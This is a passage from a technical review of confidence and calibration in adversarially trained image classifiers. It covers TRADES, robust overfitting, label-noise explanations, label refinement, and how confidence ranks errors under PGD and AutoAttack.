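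Croce and colleagues measured smoothness by searching around each image for the two inputs whose outputs differ most relative to the distance between them. Among CIFAR-10 networks with the same WideResNet architecture, the standard model was the least smooth at every layer. Across a larger set of architectures, models with smoother output layers tended to have higher robust accuracy. Part of this could reflect smaller logits, since halving all the logits also halves their rate of change. Croce and colleagues therefore also computed a version that ignores the overall size of the outputs. By that measure, the smoothness of the robust models was of a similar order of magnitude.

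### How TRADES pulls clean predictions towards attacked ones

TRADES also lowers confidence, and does so more directly, through the term that penalises differences between clean and attacked predictions. Training can reduce this penalty by making the attacked prediction more like the clean one, or by making the clean prediction more like the attacked one, which usually lowers confidence on the clean input. A model that gives every input the same probabilities would have no penalty. Zhang and colleagues describe the term as encouraging smooth outputs. They also construct a problem in which the classes alternate in strips of width ε, and show that the best solution approaches the same answer for every input as the weight of the term grows.

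The example with two normal distributions shows how strongly the weight affects confidence. At the calibrated slope of 2, a small change in slope barely alters the ordinary loss, but a shallower slope reduces the penalty, so the optimum must lie below 2. Minimising the TRADES loss numerically, with μ = s = 1 and ε = 0.5 as before, gives these results:

| Training | Slope | Confidence at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
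| Ordinary | 2 | 88% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | about 1.5 | 82% |
| Standard adversarial training | 1 | 73% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | about 0.7 | 67% |

At a weight of 6, which Zhang and colleagues used for their most robust CIFAR-10 model, the slope is below the value that is calibrated on attacked inputs, so TRADES would be underconfident even under attack in this example. Accuracy is the same in all four rows, even though calibration differs.

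### Logits in robust networks

Studies of trained networks confirm that adversarial training shrinks the logits. Shafahi and colleagues started from an estimate of how large a perturbation must be to change the predicted class:

ε needed ≈ (logit of the correct class − logit of another class) / (sum of the absolute pixel gradients of that difference)

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial training shrank the logit gap but shrank the gradients much more, so the ratio of the gap to the gradients rose. Training against stronger attacks also produced smaller logits than training against weak ones. The formula treats the network as linear near each image, which seems adequate for small perturbations. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it predicted 55.0% robust accuracy, and the accuracy measured under attack was 55.6% to 56.2%.

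Low confidence does not in itself make a classifier robust. Dividing all the logits by 2 lowers confidence, but it halves both the gap and its gradients, so their ratio and the perturbation needed to change the prediction stay the same.

*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-18 networks with and without adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On both datasets, the largest logits were lower on average after adversarial training. The gap between the top two logits was most often close to zero and seldom above 5. With ten classes, a gap of 5 means a confidence of at least 94%, while a gap of 1 means a confidence between 23% and 73%. Within an adversarially trained network, the images with large gaps best withstood attack, so low confidence was at least partly a sign of vulnerability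 to attack.

Ledda and colleagues measured the calibration of 23 RobustBench models with a signed ECE. On clean images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and 7 of the 8 ImageNet models were underconfident. The average gap was 19 points on CIFAR-10 and about 12 on ImageNet. The two exceptions were overconfident by 1 point. These results extend the evidence for underconfidence to models from 2023 and to vision transformers. They also show the direction of the error on ImageNet, which Hesse and colleagues' metric could not. However, the study included no standard models for comparison, and the newest ImageNet models also used data augmentation and weight averaging, which may have affected their confidence.

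Ledda and colleagues take the results as support for their theory, but any mechanism that lowers confidence would fit them equally well. The differences between models are harder to explain. If training simply matched confidence to accuracy under attack, the most robust models should be the most confident. Two of the CIFAR-10 models show the reverse:

| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Underconfidence | Implied mean confidence |
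|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 by Engstrom and colleagues (2019) | 87% | 49% | 9 points | 78% |
| WideResNet variant by Peng and colleagues (2023) | 93% | 71% | 27 points | 66% |

Training details evidently matter a great deal. The older network may have fitted its attacked training images more closely, which would have raised its confidence without making it more robust on new images.

### Where the simple example fails

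In the example, a single temperature fully corrects the clean predictions because adversarial training changes only the slope. In real networks, adversarial training also changes which images the network is confident about. Seguin and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images of each class by confidence and compared the rankings of different networks. They found that 11.8% of images moved by more than half the length of the ranking between a standard and a robust network, compared with about 1.1% between two robust networks. The robust networks gave their highest confidence mainly to objects on plain backgrounds. Temperature scaling cannot reproduce such a change, which may be one reason it did not fully close the calibration gap that Croce and colleagues found.

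The example also assumes unlimited data. With limited data, even ordinary logistic regression tends to be overconfident. In simulations with 100 input variables, *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* found this at every sample size tested, from 400 to 10,000 examples. On a finite dataset, this tendency therefore counteracts the drop in confidence from adversarial training, and how underconfident the model ends up depends on the relative size of the two effects.

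The most serious difference from the example is that a large network can nearly memorize its training set. In the example, some attacked inputs always fall on the wrong side of the boundary, and these errors keep the slope down. A network that classifies nearly all its attacked training images correctly has almost no such errors, so it can keep lowering the loss by enlarging its logits. Seguin and colleagues saw this late in a run of 200 epochs, when the logit gaps on training images became about as large as in a standard network, while those on test images stayed much smaller.

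## Why does confidence rise when adversarial training runs too long?

As a network memorizes its attacked training images, it becomes more confident on test images too, even though its accuracy on attacked test images is falling. Versions of the same network saved halfway through training and at the end can therefore have similar clean accuracy but very different calibration.

### Robust overfitting

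In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) described this fall in accuracy and named it robust overfitting. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by a factor of ten after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Clean accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6%, so a developer who checked only that would not notice the problem.

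The same thing happened on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset and threat model | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), l-infinity 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, l2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 points |
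| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 points |

The ImageNet result comes from further training a published model. It is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 9 points over the last five epochs, and clean accuracy also fell during this training.

TRADES also overfits, and so do networks whose learning rate falls gradually instead of in steps. The best remedy Rice and colleagues found was early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that does best under attack on images held back from training. With 1,000 such images, a smaller network reached 53.1% robust accuracy, close to the 53.3% of the best version in the whole run. Penalties on large weights and stronger data augmentation, used on their own, did no better than early stopping. With early stopping, ordinary adversarial training reached 57.7%, slightly above the published 56.6% for TRADES. Much of the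 apparent progress since 2017 had come from early stopping.

### Confidence during training

*Soften to Defend* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tracked confidence through a similar run, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It recorded mean confidence separately for right and wrong predictions, on both clean and attacked test images. Confidence rose for both kinds of prediction, though ideally it would rise for right ones and fall for wrong ones.

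On attacked images, the ECE rose steeply after the learning rate dropped. Between the most robust checkpoint (a saved version of the network) and the final one, it went from 0.18 to 0.43 under a 10-step PGD attack and from 0.07 to 0.39 under Square Attack.

If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so these figures allow a rough estimate of confidence. Robust accuracy fell from 50.7% to 41.4% in this run, so mean confidence on attacked images must have risen from about 69% to about 84%. The ECE grew by 25 points, about 9 from lost accuracy and 16 from higher confidence.

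The estimate uses accuracies from a 20-step attack and ECE values from a 10-step one, though this mismatch probably matters little. A more serious weakness is that Yu and colleagues, like Grabinski and colleagues, define the ECE with a power they don't specify. If that power is above 1, their values overstate the ordinary ECE, and the true confidence is lower than estimated.

In the example with two normal distributions, adversarial training left the model calibrated on attacked inputs. But a network that can memorize its 50,000 training images matches its confidence to its accuracy on those images, which is far higher than its accuracy on new ones.

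### Does the checkpoint explain the conflict over clean images?

Yu and colleagues also report that their adversarially trained network was better calibrated on clean images than a standard one. The RobustBench survey found the opposite for most published models.

The two results may describe different stages of training. Developers who publish a robust model want the highest robust accuracy, so they have good reason to release an early checkpoint. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) traces the practice of stopping early to the original TRADES code, which cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76. Confidence has had little time to rise by then. Yu and colleagues instead followed their network to the end of training.

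Their numbers are compatible with this explanation. The network's clean accuracy was 80.7% at the most robust checkpoint and 82.4% at the end. Attacks normally lower a robust network's average confidence, so its confidence on clean images should be at least as high as the estimates for attacked ones:

| | Most robust checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80.7% | 82.4% |
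| Estimated confidence on attacked images | 69% | 84% |
| Possible gap on clean images | up to 12 points underconfident | at least 2 points overconfident |

If the estimates are right, the early checkpoint may well be underconfident on clean images, while the final one is not. Mean confidence may have matched clean accuracy at some point between the two. Training for too long would then improve calibration on clean images but make it much worse on attacked ones.

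This does not show that the robust network was better calibrated than a standard one. The standard network's ECE was probably below 5%, so the robust network could have a lower one only while its confidence was within about 5 points of its accuracy. Yu and colleagues tabulate ECE values only for attacked images, so the size of any advantage on clean images is uncertain.

Other kinds of training offer some indirect support. *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks with several methods and found that most were worse calibrated at the last epoch than at the epoch with the best validation accuracy. If longer training raises confidence, it worsens the calibration of an overconfident network but could improve that of an underconfident one.

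The choice of standard model may matter as much as the checkpoint. When Hesse and colleagues limited their ImageNet comparison to models like those of Grabinski and colleagues, the adversarially trained models were better calibrated after all, with an average ECE of 0.09 against 0.27 for standard models. Overconfidence alone can't raise a model's ECE above its error rate, which is 20% to 24% for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so some of those standard models were probably underconfident themselves.

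The checkpoint explanation is therefore a hypothesis. None of these studies measured the signed gap between confidence and accuracy on clean images at both checkpoints of one adversarial training run and compared it with the gap for a standard network with the same architecture and data. That experiment would be easy to run and would probably show whether the explanation is correct.

### Old labels on attacked images

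Fitting the training images more closely makes the network worse under attack. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) attributes this to the labels. The paper starts from the premise that every image has a true label distribution, the probabilities that an ideal judge would give to each class.

Suppose an attack makes 100 photographs that are certainly of cats look slightly more like other animals, so that an ideal judge would now say "cat" with only 90% probability for each. New labels drawn from these probabilities would differ from the originals for about 10 images. Adversarial training instead copies the label from the clean photograph, with a target of 1 for "cat" and 0 for everything else (a one-hot label). Dong and colleagues count this mismatch as 10% label noise. Because the attack alters every image, even a slight shift in each adds up to a lot of noise.

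A network that gives "cat" a probability of 90% on a training image of a cat already classifies it correctly, but training with a one-hot label still pushes that probability toward 100%. Early in training, the network mostly learns patterns that many images share. Later it starts to memorize individual images and their labels, and its confidence on them approaches 100%. What it memorizes does not help it classify new attacked images.

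Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on this noise, assuming that the true probabilities vary smoothly with the input:

label noise ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − q) · σₘ/L − (ε²/4) · σ_M − sampling error

Here ε is the perturbation limit and q is the data quality, meaning the average true probability of the assigned label on clean images. L bounds how fast the true probabilities change, and σₘ and σ_M bound their curvature. For small ε, the noise grows with ε and shrinks as q approaches 1. Consistent with this, robust overfitting in their experiments was weaker with smaller perturbations and on a subset of images that an ensemble of networks classified most confidently.

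However, if every clean image is unambiguous, then q equals 1, the first term vanishes, and the bound does not guarantee any noise. The cat example starts from such images, so it assumes the shift in the true distribution rather than deriving it. It is also debatable whether a perturbation too small for people to notice changes a photograph's true label distribution.

Two control experiments are more persuasive because they do not depend on the bound. In the first, Dong and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then ran ordinary training on this fixed set. The network overfitted strongly when the perturbations were large, such as 16/255, but not when it was trained on the original images. In the second, they instead added random noise of up to 80/255, which made the images about as hard to classify as the adversarial ones, and the network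 did not overfit. The overfitting therefore depends on the perturbations being adversarial, not just on the images being harder.

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) offer a plausible explanation for why clean accuracy survives. To fit a wrongly labelled image, a network must give the wrong answer at that point and usually in a small region around it. Few clean test images fall in such regions, but an attacker can push many images into them. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions on the data, any classifier that perfectly fits a training set with even a few random label errors is vulnerable in this way. The theorem concerns wrong labels, whereas the labels in Dong and colleagues' account are merely too certain, so it supports that account only by analogy.

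### The link to double descent

In standard training with noisy labels, test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again as training continues, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. If adversarial training has noisy labels built in, it should show the same curve, and robust overfitting would be the rise in the middle.

Dong and colleagues tested this by training far longer than usual. With a large network and a fixed learning rate, robust test error began to fall again after 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network the error fell and then rose, and in a small one it fell throughout. Standard training with noisy labels produces the same pattern. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020) also connect double descent with noise in *Self-Adaptive Training*. When they used a model's own predictions to correct its training, test error no longer rose and fell a second time as they increased the model's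 size.

Rice and colleagues had concluded that robust overfitting and double descent are separate, because wider networks ended up more robust but longer training reduced robustness at every width. Their conclusion conflicts less than it seems to with the finding of a second descent, since they looked for one mainly by varying the width and stopped training much earlier. The second descent is also of little practical use, because it did not appear within 1,000 epochs when the learning rate fell in steps, the schedule that gave Rice and colleagues their best results.

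### Self-Guided Label Refinement

Softening one-hot labels is a natural remedy if they are too certain, but Yu and colleagues first looked for further signs of memorization. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shrinks towards zero in ordinary training on clean labels. In adversarial training, it stayed roughly constant until the learning rate dropped and then grew, as earlier work had observed in standard training with many wrong labels.

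Their method, Self-Guided Label Refinement, replaces the one-hot label with

target = r · (running average of the model's predictions) + (1 − r) · (one-hot label)

The running average mixes predictions on the clean and attacked versions of an image, and combines new predictions with older ones. If r is 0.2 and the average for a cat picture is 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% other classes, the target is 92% cat, 6% dog and 2% other classes. Label smoothing would give every wrong class the same share, but here dog gets more than any other wrong class because the network assigned it a higher probability.

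The target has no fixed ceiling. If the network's predictions and their average reach 92% cat, the new target is 98.4%, and so on towards 100%. In principle, then, the method slows the rise in confidence and does not stop it. Over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 this was enough to remove most of the overfitting:

| Training method | PGD, best | PGD, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
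| Adversarial training | 50.7% | 41.4% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| Adversarial training with refinement | 56.4% | 55.9% | 51.2% | 50.2% |
| TRADES | 53.3% | 50.3% | 49.0% | 46.8% |
| TRADES with refinement | 55.8% | 55.4% | 50.7% | 50.1% |

Yu and colleagues highlight a robust accuracy of up to 56.4%, from ordinary adversarial training with refinement, and a generalization gap of only 0.4 points, from TRADES with refinement. The gap is the difference between the best and final checkpoints under PGD, not the usual difference between training and test accuracy. Under the stronger AutoAttack, the best robust accuracy is 51.2%, and the gain from refinement at the best checkpoint shrinks from 5.7 to 3.5 points.

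Too much softening backfires. With r = 0.8 and no extra temperature, clean accuracy fell to 69.1% and robust accuracy to 48.3%.

Refinement had a mixed effect on calibration. Under PGD, it kept the ECE at about 0.10 to the end of training, compared with 0.43 without it. Under Square Attack, it lowered the final ECE from 0.39 to 0.22 but raised the ECE at the best checkpoint from 0.07 to 0.20. The refined network is probably underconfident on attacked images, because its ECE was higher under Square Attack than under PGD. Square Attack is weaker and leaves accuracy higher, which increases the ECE of an underconfident network and reduces that of an overconfident one. Without refinement, the ECE was lower under Square Attack, which suggests overconfidence. Yu and colleagues concede that their model is still not well calibrated.

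### Other explanations of robust overfitting

The benefit of softer labels does not prove that label noise is the cause. Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, suspect that the network's certainty is itself a cause. They compared the best and final checkpoints on attacked training images and found that the final one classified almost all of them correctly and had a wider spread among its logits. They call this overconfidence, despite the high accuracy. In their method, each training step first adjusts the weights to make the network less certain about attacked images, then generates new ones to train on. This reduced robust overfitting, which suggests that high certainty is at least part of the cause.

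Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, describe how a network stops using features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, help to tell cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the logit for "truck" when the picture shows a car, which adds some loss when the labels are one-hot. While the loss is large, shared features still help the network. Once the loss is small, the network can reduce it further by dropping them and relying on features of a single class, such as the shape of a car's roof. In their 200-epoch run, the use of shared features grew until the most robust checkpoint, at epoch 108, and then declined.

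This account fits the rise in confidence well, since features that point to only one class widen the gap between logits. It also explains why soft labels help, because they leave some probability for "truck" in a picture of a car. It complements the label-noise account, since one-hot targets are the cause in both. Softer targets do not always eliminate the problem, though. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack still fell by 3.2 points with the proposed softer targets, compared with 5.6 points with one-hot labels.

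Two works from 2025 explain robust overfitting without reference to the labels. One of them, *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), attributes it to statistical error: training guards against perturbations of the images but not against the chance that a finite training set misrepresents the data. An experiment by Rice and colleagues is consistent with this view. They added 500,000 images labelled by a standard classifier and stopped training early, and robust accuracy rose to 59.8%. No other method they tried clearly improved on early stopping alone.

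*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes robust overfitting to the attacker's objective. The usual attacker maximizes cross-entropy, but a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer. The paper instead has the attacker try to push the logit of a wrong class above that of the correct one, and robust overfitting disappeared in its experiments. This result is hard to explain if the labels are the whole cause. But Dong and colleagues found overfitting when they trained on a fixed set of perturbed images, with no attacker adapting during training, so the contest between attacker and developer can't be the whole cause either.

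Researchers have not settled on one explanation. *Does Order Matter* (2026) still describes the gap between robust training and test error as a persistent challenge, and lists further explanations based on training stability and on how complex a robust classifier must be. A useful next step for calibration would be to measure whether confidence on attacked test images still rises when the attacker's objective changes and robust accuracy no longer falls.

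## How reliable is confidence on attacked and corrupted images?

Adversarial training can improve calibration on images damaged by noise or blur, even when it worsens calibration on clean ones. Under attack, an adversarially trained classifier's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones far better than a standard classifier's does. The calibration benefit depends on the dataset and the size of the training perturbations, and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones depends heavily on the attack.

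Calibration and ranking need separate tests, because a classifier that is 20 points overconfident on every foggy image may still give its right answers higher confidence than its errors.

### Why low confidence can suit harder images

The example with two normal distributions shows how a model that is underconfident on clean inputs can be calibrated on harder ones. Suppose we add random noise with variance 1 to each input instead of attacking it. The variance within each class doubles from 1 to 2, so the calibrated slope, 2μ divided by the variance, falls from 2 to 1. Adversarial training with ε = 0.5 produced this same slope.

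| | Clean inputs | Noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of both models | 84.1% | 76.0% |
| Mean confidence after ordinary training | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Mean confidence after adversarial training | 73.5% | 76.0% |

Noise pushes many inputs further from the boundary, so the ordinary model becomes slightly more confident even as its accuracy falls by 8 points. The adversarially trained model's confidence matches its accuracy exactly only because of the numbers chosen. It would still be underconfident with weaker noise and would be overconfident with stronger noise.

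Temperature scaling on clean inputs gives the adversarially trained model the ordinary model's slope, which makes it just as overconfident as the ordinary model on noisy inputs. So if low confidence were the only benefit of adversarial training on corrupted images, temperature scaling should remove that benefit.

### Calibration on corrupted photographs

Kireev and colleagues found that it does not disappear. They used CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. For each threat model, they chose the training ε that gave the highest accuracy on corrupted images. This was 1/255 for l-infinity and 0.1 for l2, much smaller than the usual 8/255 and 0.5. They chose the temperatures on clean images only.

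| Training of the ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted ECE | Corrupted ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 2.9% | 16.6% | 11.3% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity | 93.3% | 82.7% | 3.9% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Adversarial, l2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 3.7% | 10.5% | 5.8% |

All of these networks had best temperatures above 1, which means they were overconfident even on clean images, so low confidence can't explain these results. If they were also overconfident in every bin on corrupted images, their mean confidence there was their accuracy plus their ECE, or about 91% for the standard network and 94% for the l2 network. The l2 network was probably more confident than the standard one, and better calibrated only because its accuracy was almost 9 points higher.

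With larger perturbations, low confidence does seem to reduce the ECE. At ε = 8/255, accuracy on corrupted images was 73.8%, slightly below that of the standard network, yet the ECE tended to fall as ε grew. Since accuracy was no better, the lower ECE at this ε must come mainly from lower confidence. Kireev and colleagues say they expected the trend, because a classifier that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated. A low ECE that results from low confidence is therefore weak evidence that the confidence is useful.

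The improvement did not carry over to ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet containing every tenth class. Adversarial training barely changed accuracy on corrupted images, which was 47.5% for the standard network, 47.7% for the l-infinity network and 48.4% for the l2 network. ECE was 10.0%, 12.4% and 9.4% respectively. After temperature scaling it was 6.4%, 10.9% and 6.5%, so l2 training no longer had an advantage and l-infinity training was clearly worse. This fits the explanation that the CIFAR-10 networks were better calibrated because they were more accurate.

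A developer who mainly cares about corruptions also has better options than adversarial training alone. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of randomly transformed copies of each image, reached 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C with an ECE of 6.9%, or 3.2% after temperature scaling, and kept 95.0% accuracy on clean images. Kireev and colleagues combined AugMix with their variant of adversarial training, which perturbs the network's internal features as well as the pixels. The combination did better on CIFAR-10-C, with 88.5% accuracy and an ECE of 4.5%, or 1.3% after temperature scaling.

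### Ranking on corrupted photographs

The results differ widely across the 15 corruptions included in the averages. In the experiments by Kireev and colleagues, l2 training raised accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 47.1% to 83.4%. But it lowered accuracy on foggy images from 88.5% to 77.5% and on images with altered contrast from 76.4% to 63.5%.

Grabinski and colleagues found a similar split when they tested their pairs of robust and standard CIFAR-10 models on corrupted images at the second-highest severity. The robust models' confidence generally separated right from wrong answers better, but it did worse on fog, brightness, contrast and saturation, which all change the colours of the image. Adversarial training might therefore not help a camera system that has to cope with fog, even if the average result is good.

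Among adversarially trained models, corruption seems to reduce accuracy much more than it reduces the ability of confidence to rank correct predictions above wrong ones. Sournac and colleagues measured both for six training methods. With standard adversarial training and basic data augmentation, accuracy fell from 85.1% on clean images to 76.1% on corrupted ones, while the AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.85. The AUROC of the other five methods also fell by about 0.02 or less. A threshold on confidence would still let more errors through than on clean images, because the models make more errors on corrupted ones.

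### Robust and standard models under attack

A standard model is badly overconfident under a strong attack, since its accuracy is close to zero and its confidence remains high. The experiment by Yu and colleagues showed that a robust model's calibration under attack depends on how long it is trained. Grabinski and colleagues also report ECE values under attack, but they presumably calculated them in the same doubtful way as their values for clean images.

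Their ranking results do not have this problem, because the AUROC does not involve the ECE. They attacked the models with PGD and with Square Attack. Most adversarial training uses gradient-based attacks, so Square Attack, which needs no gradients, tests whether the benefit extends to an unfamiliar kind of attack. They published AUROC values for six individual CIFAR-10 models:

| Model | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
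|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PreActResNet-18 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Robust PreActResNet-18 by Rebuffi and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Robust PreActResNet-18 with frequency low cut pooling | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Standard WideResNet-28-10 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Robust WideResNet-28-10 by Carmon and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Robust WideResNet-28-10 by Dai and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

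Under PGD, the standard models have AUROCs of 0.09 and 0.28, far below 0.5, so their wrong answers usually have higher confidence than their right ones. A confidence threshold would therefore do harm, because it would reject right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. The exact values mean little because a standard model gets very few attacked images right, but the failure is clear, and Grabinski and colleagues found the same pattern in their averages over all models.

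The results for Square Attack are harder to interpret because Grabinski and colleagues' table and discussion disagree. In the table, the robust models have an AUROC of 0.97 or more, while the standard models have 0.83 and 0.91. The gap is smaller than under PGD, but the robust models still have an advantage. In the discussion, however, they write that robust and standard models are equally able to detect their errors under this attack, and they conclude that robust models overfit to the kind of attack used in training. The two groups were nearly level in a different comparison, which set correct answers on clean images against errors on attacked ones.

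Their Square Attack may also have been too weak on the CIFAR datasets to support the conclusion about overfitting. Standard models were at least as accurate as robust ones under it, which is surprising for an attack that is part of AutoAttack. On ImageNet, the same attack cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 11.5%, while the five robust models kept between 42% and 61%. The robust models' resistance therefore extended to a gradient-free attack on that dataset.

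### Six training methods compared

Robust models also differ among themselves, and higher robust accuracy does not always come with a better ranking. The most controlled evidence is again the benchmark by Sournac and colleagues. They trained WideResNet-34-10 and PreActResNet-18 networks with six existing methods and four kinds of data augmentation. The methods are:

- standard adversarial training (AT) and TRADES
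- both of these with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training
- IKL-AT, which resembles TRADES but uses a modified form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence
- TRADES-EMFF, which adds a component that models uncertainty by combining evidence from several sets of features.

Their main metric is AUGRC, where lower is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) introduces it to replace the area under the ordinary risk-coverage curve, which a few highly confident errors can unduly affect. AUGRC combines accuracy and ranking. A model with a 40% error rate scores 20% if its confidence is random and 8% if its ranking is perfect. With a 30% error rate, these scores are 15% and 4.5%. A more accurate model can therefore get a better AUGRC with a worse ranking, so the AUROC is needed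 as well.

The following table gives averages over the four augmentations for the larger network on CIFAR-10. The AUGRC column averages clean and AutoAttack results.

| Method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AUGRC | AUROC, clean | AUROC, AutoAttack | AUROC, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 51.6% | 7.85% | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| AT with AWP | 52.8% | 8.02% | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| TRADES | 51.7% | 8.49% | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
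| TRADES with AWP | 55.1% | 7.68% | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| IKL-AT | 55.8% | 8.00% | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 50.8% | 8.51% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

These values come from a benchmark that ranks predictions by entropy rather than by confidence in the strict sense. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the classes, while confidence uses only the largest probability. The two usually give similar rankings.

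Sournac and colleagues report that IKL-AT is more robust than standard adversarial training but gives poorer uncertainty estimates. Mean accuracy over clean and attacked images rises from 68.05% with standard adversarial training to 69.90% with IKL-AT, while AUGRC worsens from 7.85% to 8.00%.

Their detailed results show that the loss comes entirely from clean images, where AUGRC rises from 3.2% to 4.2%. AUGRC improves under AutoAttack, from 12.5% to 11.8%. IKL-AT has a lower AUROC in both conditions, but under attack its higher accuracy outweighs the poorer ranking. The overall difference of 0.15 points is also small, since AUGRC for standard adversarial training varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 0.33 points.

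Robustness and ranking do not always conflict. On CIFAR-100, again with the larger network, IKL-AT has both higher accuracy and a clearly better AUGRC, 17.6% against 19.7%. The conflict is much stronger with the smaller network on CIFAR-10, where IKL-AT raises accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.2% to 49.8% but worsens AUGRC from 9.1% to 10.9%. A developer therefore can't safely infer the quality of a model's ranking from its robust accuracy and has to measure the ranking directly. Sournac and colleagues also propose their own method, EV-AT, which has a better AUGRC than all six on CIFAR-10 with the larger network.

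### How many attacked images can a model safely answer?

Sournac and colleagues calculated what share of inputs three of the methods could answer under AutoAttack if a user accepts a 5% error rate among the answers. For the larger network trained with AugMix on CIFAR-10, TRADES with AWP could answer 26%, IKL-AT 23% and TRADES-EMFF 18%.

IKL-AT had an AUROC of 0.91 under attack, so their conclusion that uncertainty no longer separates correct from incorrect predictions in this setting is too strong. Of 1,000 attacked images, IKL-AT classified about 554 correctly and 446 incorrectly. A threshold that accepts 230 of these predictions with a 5% error rate lets through about 218 of the correct ones (39%) and 12 of the incorrect ones (less than 3%).

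Coverage is low mainly because the model is wrong so often under attack. A 5% error rate requires 19 right answers for every wrong one, but the model gets only 1.2 right for every wrong one when it answers every image. Even if its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could answer at most 58% of the images. Better confidence estimates could therefore raise coverage from 23% to at most 58%, and only higher robust accuracy could raise that limit.

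### Why the choice of attack matters

For every method, AUROC is surprisingly high under AutoAttack, well above its value on clean images and far above its value under 20-step PGD. The AUGRC of standard adversarial training is also better under AutoAttack than under PGD (12.5% against 15.5%), even though AutoAttack causes more errors. It would be odd if the stronger attack really made errors easier to spot.

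The likely reason is that the two attacks return different images when they fail. The standard implementation of AutoAttack returns the original image if none of its four attacks changes the answer. The remaining right answers are therefore all on clean images whose predictions the attack could not flip. Seguin and colleagues found that such images tend to have large gaps between their logits, and they therefore tend to have high confidence. PGD normally returns the perturbed image even when it fails. It lowers the confidence of many right answers without changing them, which makes them harder to tell from errors.

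This difference probably also affects how the methods compare. Under AutoAttack, standard adversarial training has the best ranking of the six and IKL-AT the worst. Under 20-step PGD, all six have almost the same AUROC, between 0.75 and 0.77. Grabinski and colleagues report values of 0.96 to 0.98 for robust models under PGD. These are much closer to the AutoAttack results, so their PGD may also have left images unaltered when it failed.

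More PGD steps make little difference. For standard adversarial training with Cutout, going from 20 steps to 100 changed AUGRC only from 15.4% to 15.5%. The attacker's goal probably matters more. AutoAttack counts any wrong answer as a success, however low its confidence, and PGD raises the loss on the correct class without aiming for high confidence in a particular wrong one. An attacker who knows the model rejects low-confidence predictions would look for high-confidence errors, so even an AUROC of 0.76 may be too optimistic.

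## Can low confidence be used to reject adversarial inputs?

A confidence threshold can reject some adversarial inputs, and it rejects more if training makes the network uncertain about perturbed images. However, an attacker who knows about the threshold can search for inputs that the network misclassifies with high confidence. One method based on rejecting low-confidence inputs did much worse when other researchers attacked it than in its original evaluation.

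Ordinary adversarial training can leave a network confidently wrong on perturbations just beyond the training limit ε, or on a different kind of perturbation. To fix this, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) proposed *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (CCAT), which trains the network to be less confident as the perturbation grows, until it gives every class the same probability at ε. They expected the network to remain uncertain on larger and unfamiliar perturbations, so that a confidence threshold could reject them.

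### How CCAT trains a network

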